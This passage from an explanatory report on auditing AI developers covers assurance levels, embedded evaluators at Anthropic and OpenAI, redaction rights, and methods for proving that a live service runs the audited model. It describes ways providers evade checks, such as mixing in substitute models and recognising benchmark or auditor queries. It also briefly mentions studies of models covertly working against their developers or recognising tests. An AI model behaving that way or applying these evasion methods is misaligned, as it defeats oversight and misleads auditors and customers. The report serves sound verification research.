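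Training records can show what a developer rewarded a model for, which data it used and which problems it noticed. Deployment records can show which versions ran, for whom and with which settings. With both, an auditor could check Larkfield's claim that it had removed customers' CVs from the training data, or find the undisclosed build with looser settings. But Larkfield's own staff and software create these records, so a missing entry might mean that nothing happened, that somebody forgot to record an event, or that somebody deleted the entry.

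Interviews help the auditor work out what is missing. An engineer might mention that the team usually tests urgent fixes after release, which no written procedure would show. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". What they say is only a lead until the auditor finds a log or a second witness to support it. Who picks the interviewees also matters. If Larkfield offers four managers who helped write the safety procedures, the auditor will learn how the procedures should work. The auditor should then ask to speak to the engineers who were on duty when something went wrong.

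### How much an audit takes on trust

Two auditors could both say they had "audited Larkfield's model" after doing very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | mainly the properties of a particular system | much of what the company says | the best existing practice |
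| AAL-2 | more confidential information, and risks across the company | less of what the company says | a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | still less | not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | the same range, closely enough to rule out material deception | nothing that could hide such a deception | not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test Larkfield's model with the filters off but accept the company's word that it runs no other model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff, read minutes and compare the list of models with internal logs, while still assuming the logs are genuine. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

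Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To rule out deception at Larkfield, for example, the auditor would have to establish that the company had no second set of records, no secret training run and no undisclosed model on rented machines. The auditor can't prove this by reading the files Larkfield hands over, because Larkfield may have held some back. The auditor would need a way to account for the company's computing hardware and confirm what was running on it, and a team large and trusted enough to keep watching. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research on such methods, and want the leading companies to try AAL-3 audits early.

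Several companies have since allowed deeper access than a typical pre-release test provides. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

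That pilot and the arrangements that followed in the autumn have some features of AAL-2, especially the use of confidential information. But most of them cover one subject in depth, and a company-wide audit at AAL-2 would also have to cover areas such as the security of weights and user data. They are still far from AAL-4, because six visitors with staff laptops can find a lot but can't rule out a dataset kept somewhere they have no reason to look.

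### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge and acted on it first. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

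| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | models, safety practices and risk management | internal tools, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk staff | its own reports; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
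| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour, monitoring records | its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | results on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
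| Goodfire at OpenAI | the internals of models during training | model internals | some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly stronger than it is, because Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture but said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

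The projects at OpenAI are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months on four questions: whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will begin with a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

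Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms of access. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each person after checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

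Critics pointed out that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and the questions they will study, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

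Goodfire's role differs most from an auditor's. OpenAI's researchers are meant to use Goodfire's findings to improve their models, an arrangement Mowshowitz likens to contract work. That may well make the models safer, but getting help with debugging requires a different relationship from getting a credible verdict.

### Who controls the report

Most of these evaluators can publish without the company's permission, but the company can still influence what they publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

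Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against misunderstandings, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's work, but it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that only its staff can supply. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This helps, but a reader who learns that OpenAI would not confirm "a statement about monitoring" can't tell whether the statement was trivial or alarming.

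The most important restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that worries Apollo most. Transluce will examine at least one of these models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where it can also take complaints about access or redactions. The committee could act on a bad result from an internal model, but if it didn't, outsiders would have no way of knowing about the result.

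OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles for outside assessors that it published in September include time to fix problems before a report comes out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report describes a safeguard flaw that attackers could exploit, and researchers who find software flaws often give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing. It makes much less sense for a finding that a company skipped a promised test, because nobody can exploit that. A contract could set a short maximum delay for exploitable flaws and allow none for other findings.

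After the right to publish at all, the most valuable right an evaluator can negotiate is probably the right to describe the conditions of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". These details let readers give less weight to a report based on poor access, and compare companies. If Larkfield refused three requests for training records and a competitor refused none, customers might reasonably draw conclusions about the two companies before reading either report's findings.

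### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, was the first large result of deep access at Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration because dangerous abilities may arrive faster than safeguards if AI can do most of the work of building better AI.

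METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for those eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

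METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many tests. On that index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

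In one check, METR included models from all developers in the calculation, and the figure for Anthropic fell noticeably, to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

Readers can follow this part of the argument, but they can't see most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the preset categories it had announced in October. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, say that the redactions mattered,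 and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter more because, as METR reports, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. Readers would lose very little if a company redacted only the serial number of a server that was plainly running an unapproved model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for standard audits, and that nobody can develop standards from opaque judgements. On this view, the field most needs evaluators to provide evidence that other researchers can examine and dispute.

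Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also plausible. A detailed account of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same, and the report is about the danger of everyone going faster. The best compromise is probably to let more people see the evidence without publishing it. A second team could review the unredacted files and say whether it agreed with METR, or a regulator could read them. The Illinois Act, however, requires developers to send officials only a redacted copy of each audit report, so officials, like METR's readers, might be unable to check the conclusions against the full evidence.

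Even so, the assessment established more than outsiders could have alone. The public learned that people who had seen the internal data estimated about a twofold speed-up, how uncertain that estimate was, and that most of the case for it was not public. This is informative for readers who trust METR's competence and honesty, but those who don't are left with the analysis of test scores and a list of missing evidence, which is weak support for such an important claim.

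### Checking that a control works

Much of an auditor's work with records is checking whether a company does what it has promised. Accountants do this by testing controls, the steps meant to ensure that a rule is followed. Suppose Larkfield promises that nobody outside its testing team will use a new model version until the head of safety has approved the results of its cyberattack tests. To enforce this, its release software blocks any version without a signed approval from going into service.

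The auditor first asks whether the control would be enough to keep the promise if it worked perfectly. The auditor traces one recent version from the end of training to its first customer and finds that the software blocks public releases but lets engineers load an unapproved version into their own coding tool. The control is badly designed because the promise also covers internal use. Larkfield fixes the design in March.

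A well-designed control may still fail in practice, so the auditor then checks whether it operated throughout the period. It is better to start this check from the server logs than from the approvals. Larkfield's logs show that 48 versions answered requests from outside the testing team during the year. Three have no approval, and another two were approved only after they were in use, so the control worked for 43 of the 48 versions, or about 90%. An auditor who started from Larkfield's folder of 45 signed approvals would match them to 45 versions and report perfect compliance.

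The period the records cover matters as much as their number. An auditor who checked the controls only as they stood on 31 December would miss the gap that Larkfield closed in March. For this reason, accountants' SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. An auditor can test a past period only if its records still exist. If Larkfield deletes its server logs after 30 days, an auditor hired in January can't reconstruct the previous spring. The contract should therefore require the company to keep the logs from the start.

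Finally, the auditor compares decisions with the evidence behind them. On one approval form, the model's score on the cyberattack tests is 31%, below Larkfield's limit of 40%. But the test system recorded two runs, which scored 31% and 46%. Staff may have had a good reason to discard the higher score, such as a fault in the test that gave away some answers. The auditor asks who discarded it and when, looks for a reason recorded before the approval, and reruns the test if possible. An explanation written after the auditor asked is much weaker evidence.

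METR did something similar with a published document. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had significantly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

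The public wording may have been literally true, and an auditor who checked only for false statements might have passed it. The difference mattered because the company's safety policy attached consequences to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

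METR had less material when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report with five passages that the public couldn't see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Answers can clear up ambiguities, but they are still the auditee's own statements, and internal data lets a reviewer check them. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. This lets readers see how a reviewer's opinion shifted after discussions with the company.

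### Protecting secrets

Larkfield has good reasons to worry about giving auditors access, because an auditor could leak the model's weights or job applicants' personal data, as well as details of its filters. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to break into their networks. The precautions from those fields work fairly well for AI audits, though most make the auditor's work harder.

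The simplest arrangement is to keep the material on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team, bound by a strict confidentiality agreement, read it and tell their colleagues only what they need to know. Transluce's staff will work on-site at OpenAI, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. This makes it harder to carry files away, but a company can usually see what happens on its own devices. If Larkfield learned which prompts the auditor planned to use, it could train the model to pass them. Auditors should therefore keep some test questions on their own machines until just before they use them, and discuss doubtful findings away from the company's systems.

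Attackers also target auditors' own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing developers could be a more attractive target than any one of them, which is a good reason for it to hold as little of their confidential information as possible.

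A secure computing environment can reduce what each side has to reveal. The auditor sends a test program to run on machines that hold the model or the data, and only agreed results leave those machines. Larkfield could let an auditor measure interview rates across 50,000 real applications this way without handing over any CVs. The environment would have to block results for very small groups, because the average for two applicants could reveal a lot about either of them. It could also hide the test questions from Larkfield, if both sides can use the hardware to verify which program and which model are running.

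These environments work best when the auditor knows in advance what to measure. They are much worse for exploring, because an auditor who notices something odd may need to open the individual records that the environment is designed to hide. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. That might help an auditor search millions of messages, but the system could miss things, and if it were Larkfield's own model, the auditor would be relying on the product under audit. One safeguard is to plant known problems in the material and count how many appear in the summaries. The auditor should also be able to read a few randomly chosen original messages on-site.

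## Confirming that the audited model is the one in use

Even after weeks of excellent access at Larkfield, an auditor can report on a model that customers never use. The auditor tests one copy of the model, with particular settings, in a particular month. Customers get whatever Larkfield's servers are running when they send a request, which can differ from the tested copy in several ways.

| What differs in the live service | Example at Larkfield | Do the weights differ? |
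|---|---|---|
| Silent update | a newer version replaces the audited one under the same name | yes |
| Compression | the servers run a less precise copy that needs less memory | yes |
| Instructions or filters | someone rewrites the health assistant's instructions | no |
| Customer fine-tuning | an agency trains the model further on its own past hires | yes |
| Routing | a smaller model answers some requests at busy times | for those requests |
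| Special treatment of the auditor | the auditor's account gets more careful settings | possibly |

Most of these differences have ordinary causes, such as saving money or fixing a fault. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often services change. The study checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, which shift when almost anything about the model changes, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15%). The true number may be higher or lower, because the study counted only large, abrupt shifts and had no record of the real changes to compare with.

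Special treatment of the auditor is rarer but worse. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A company can do something similar online without touching its product. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw a cleaner platform than one that had screened its advertisers no better than before deserved. (A model may also recognise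 a test without any help from its maker, which is a separate problem.)

### Comparing the live service with a reference copy

The same model can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor can't confirm that a live service runs the audited model by checking whether the two give matching answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, small differences in hardware and software change the text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two small models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

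An auditor can instead compare two sets of answers statistically:

1. Run a reference copy, whose weights the auditor knows, several times on each of a fixed list of prompts.
2. Send the same prompts to the live service the same number of times, preferably from an ordinary customer's account.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

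One simple distance is based on the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same word or word fragment. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two live answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a live answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the mixed pairs would also match at about 12 positions and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers to each prompt into two random piles and recomputes the distance each time. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

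Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this test for language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, its median detection rate across the compressed and watermarked versions they tried was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Each endpoint was advertised as serving one of four Llama models that Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, and some were further from the original than a different company's model would have been.

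The test measures a difference but not its cause. A compressed copy, a software bug and a deliberate swap can all cause a failure, so the result does not mean that the eleven services were cheating. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest and said they had told none of the companies about the work before publishing it.

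### How a substitute escapes detection

A provider can save money without replacing the whole model, for example by serving a compressed version of it. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of evading checks, and most worked. Trained classifiers could tell a compressed model's text from the original's only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself also failed, because a hidden instruction could make it give another model's name. A provider can also recognise questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the genuine model.

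The most effective trick was to mix the two models. When a compressed model gave only 20% of the answers, the statistical test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider. This is because the distance the test measures shrinks with the square of the substituted share. Substituting 20% of answers produces only 0.2² = 4% of the distance that full substitution would, and substituting 10% produces 1%.

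Verification is harder because honest providers don't all run a model the same way. They choose different levels of randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default instructions. An auditor who compares them all with one reference will wrongly accuse some of them, but one who raises the threshold to allow for these differences may miss real substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that with such a threshold and a limit of 200 requests, adapted versions of two earlier tests never detected a substitute model that gave 10% of the answers. One was Gao's test, and the other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), whose researchers had already warned that they hadn't tried it against a provider who knew how it worked.

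*API-TAIL* tests whether a provider is sending some requests to a substitute model. An honest provider's settings shift all its answers together, while an occasional substitute produces a few odd ones. The auditor uses the reference model to calculate how improbable each live answer is, adjusts for the level of randomness that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations less probable than expected. Too many of these suggest a substitute. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time, and the requests for each test cost less than 16 cents.

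When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the test never caught it at 10% and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. The same release was much easier to detect when another provider served it. One of the most likely differences between Larkfield's audited and live models is that an old version has stayed in service, so passing even the best of these tests is weak evidence that the live model is the audited version.

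Cruder substitution is easier to find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions to a model and compares the answers with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the three resellers' versions scored about 37%.

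One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a benchmark would not always have exposed the swap. On difficult science questions, Zhang and colleagues measured scores of 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini and 42.9% for Qwen, a gap that an auditor could easily put down to chance. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where the scores were 14.4% and 3.3%.

The same researchers measured their tools' error rates on endpoints they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes, and Gao's test missed almost 19%. When substitution is rare, even a 3% false positive rate can make most flags wrong. If an auditor checks 1,000 services and ten of them use a substitute, LLMmap would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 30 honest services, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. An auditor should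 therefore treat a failed identity test as a reason to ask for server logs, not yet as a finding against the company.

### Watching for drift

A test on the day of the audit can't detect an update three weeks later. Repeating the full comparison every day would be expensive, but an auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap way to do this. The auditor searches for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change in the weights can make one word much more likely than the other, so a few short answers can reveal the change. The researchers report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best one that needs only the text of the answers, and they tried it on 131 endpoints.

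Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 1% false alarm rate, run every day, would wrongly report a change three or four times a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this by adding up evidence over time with statistics designed for repeated testing.

An auditor of Larkfield could record a baseline while the known weights were running, then monitor the service from outside after leaving. If the auditor instead took the baseline from the public service after Larkfield had swapped the model, every later test would only confirm that the wrong model was still running. When monitoring shows a change, Larkfield has to explain it, and someone must decide whether the audit report still applies.

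### Stronger proof

Statistical tests leave some doubt because the auditor sees only the model's answers. If the provider cooperates, the auditor can get evidence about the weights or about the computation that produced an answer.

| Evidence | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | whoever computes it on the live servers | minutes per copy | that the service answers from that file |
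| Attestation by secure hardware | the chip maker's keys, firmware and physical protection | about 3% of a busy server's output, measured on a model with 8 billion parameters | anything outside the signed measurement, such as a separate filter |
| Full proof of an answer | cryptography and the program that checks the proof | 41 to 50 times the computing time of the answer, for models with 30 to 32 billion parameters | where answers without a proof came from |
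| Spot-checked proof | the same, plus published margins for rounding errors | about 450 seconds for one proof, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters | by default, almost half of the computation |

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the weights during testing and later compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the live servers. Fingerprinting a 400-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes a little over three minutes. The auditor should also fingerprint the instructions, filters and settings, because Larkfield could change the health assistant's behaviour completely without touching the weights. A mismatch shows only that two files differ, so it can't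 distinguish a careful compression of the audited model from a completely different model.

If Larkfield's staff compute the second fingerprint, the auditor has to take their word for which file they used. Attestation by secure hardware removes much of that dependence. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't alter. Before answering a request, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded and signs it with a key its manufacturer built in. A customer can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one in the audit report.

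Cai and colleagues measured how much sealing slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. The sealed version produced 2.9% less text per second when handling 64 requests at a time, and 15% less when handling one. The leading models run across many chips at once, and this experiment doesn't show how much sealing all of those chips would slow a model.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that the customer must rely on the maker's keys and firmware, and that such schemes don't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, Nvidia itself excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the H100 protects against. Larkfield is unlikely to attempt such an attack, but a government might. Baker, Kulp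 and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the security problems severe and unsolved when rival states rely on chips.

For now, the bigger obstacle is that providers don't offer attestation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from May 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none let customers check through its model interface that an answer came from sealed hardware. Google and Amazon already sold the underlying technology for other purposes. Ansari concludes that the gap results from product decisions and that a regulator could reasonably require attestation within two or three years.

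### Proving where an answer came from

A cryptographic proof of inference needs no trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint but also allows proofs about them. It then supplies each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. Roughly speaking, the provider turns every step of the calculation into equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them. A false step would make almost every combination fail, so the provider has practically no chance of getting one past the verifier. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

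Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. Gao and colleagues dismissed them in 2024 because one system had needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test in which a later system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) proves all the computation for running 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve, from about the same time, handles a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, which uses about 16 billion parameters for each token, and keeps the weights secret. Song puts its proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what a normal serving system takes to process the same input text.

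In September, Ansari judged that zero-knowledge proofs needed roughly five to ten more years of research, partly because of their cost. That now looks too pessimistic for audits, because an auditor doesn't need a proof of every answer. Suppose Larkfield secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. If the auditor picks 300 past answers at random and demands a proof of each, the chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 6.4 cents each, the proofs would cost about $19. Larkfield would have to lock in a complete record of its answers before learning which ones the auditor picked. Otherwise, it could leave out those that came from the cheaper model.

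Sable and FlashProve are still limited to proving a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A different choice is not necessarily a worse one, because there are often several good next words. The whole-number versions of two related models scored within two percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics. But Larkfield would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and the auditor would have to test that version too.

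The two systems also prove different things. Solberg reports that FlashProve checks only one token by default, and that a reply the provider cut short would pass as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choices, but its proofs reveal some information about the weights. Someone could reconstruct a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

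Song proposes to leave the commercial service as it is and prove only random samples of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. This would also cover hidden instructions, which full proofs of the model alone do not. But at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make the proofs take 6.6 times as much computing. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is faster still, with checks that take about 12 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

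With any of these methods, the auditor should compute the commitment or fingerprint from the same weights it tested. Otherwise, even a valid proof that an answer came from a particular model would not show an employer that the model had been audited.

### When the auditee adapts its answers

A company that knows it is under audit can also leave its product unchanged and falsify the answers it gives the auditor, and it may need to falsify very few. Suppose an auditor sends the CV tool 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and allows a gap of two percentage points in interview rates. The tool's real gap is six points. Larkfield would have to change only 8 of the 400 answers to pass, according to a formula from Godinot and colleagues: (0.06 − 0.02) × 200 = 8.

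Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that if the company knows what the auditor expects, the auditor can't detect manipulated answers by checking whether they look wrong. An auditor who relies on a public dataset, for example, will accept any set of answers that fits it well enough. If one of those sets is also fair, the company can find it and send it. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can do the same for each new set of questions.

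Choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't help much either. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) shows that when a model is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats choosing them at random. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives a related limit for behaviour that depends on a hidden condition. If Larkfield used a harsher version of the tool for one request in 10,000, an auditor who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

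All these results assume that the auditor sees only the answers, and the first two also assume that the company can recognise the auditor's questions. Auditors can weaken both assumptions by keeping their own labelled data private, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend, and by finding out what answers the tool gives ordinary customers. If the auditor already knows the tool's real answers to 20 of the 400 applications, and Larkfield can't tell which 20, the audit has a 33% chance of exposing at least one of Larkfield's eight false answers (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 100 known answers, the chance is 87%. Employers who use the tool could supply these answers from their own records, much as the researchers in the Volkswagen case took their measurements on the road.

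Godinot and colleagues add a way to hide the audit inside a larger task. Larkfield would have to answer, say, 4,000 applications and lock in its answers. The auditor would then fetch 400 of them with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading records without the server learning which ones. Larkfield would have to falsify at least 80 answers instead of 8 to hide the same gap across the whole set. Larkfield could still run a fairer tool for all 4,000 and the usual one for customers, so the auditor would need some real customers' answers here too.

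Access to the company's systems is probably the better remedy when the auditor can get it. Larkfield can easily fake eight answers, but faking a year of server logs, the matching fingerprints and its engineers' recollections would be much harder.

### Open-weight models with many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and offer the model as a service. It is then much easier to check which model a service is running, because the auditor can run a reference copy without anyone's permission. Solberg notes that anyone can also recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. For a closed model, outsiders can usually compare a service only with the developer's own. They can show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, as Zhang and colleagues did, but not that the developer is serving the audited version.

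Open models are difficult to check because many hosts serve them and the hosts vary so much. *API-TAIL* could fully classify 36 endpoints, of which ten used heavily compressed weights, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's setting for randomness. The model developer's own service passed only after the test allowed for its repetition penalty. An audit of the published model therefore describes its weights well but may not describe how a particular host's service behaves.

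Hosts may also have good reasons to change a model. Gao and colleagues could often detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, so if a hospital group openly trained a model on its own guidelines, that model would fail a test against the original. The result would be correct but would do little to help patients. The group needs an audit and a fingerprint of its own version, but the developer has no duty to arrange an audit and may not know that the version exists.

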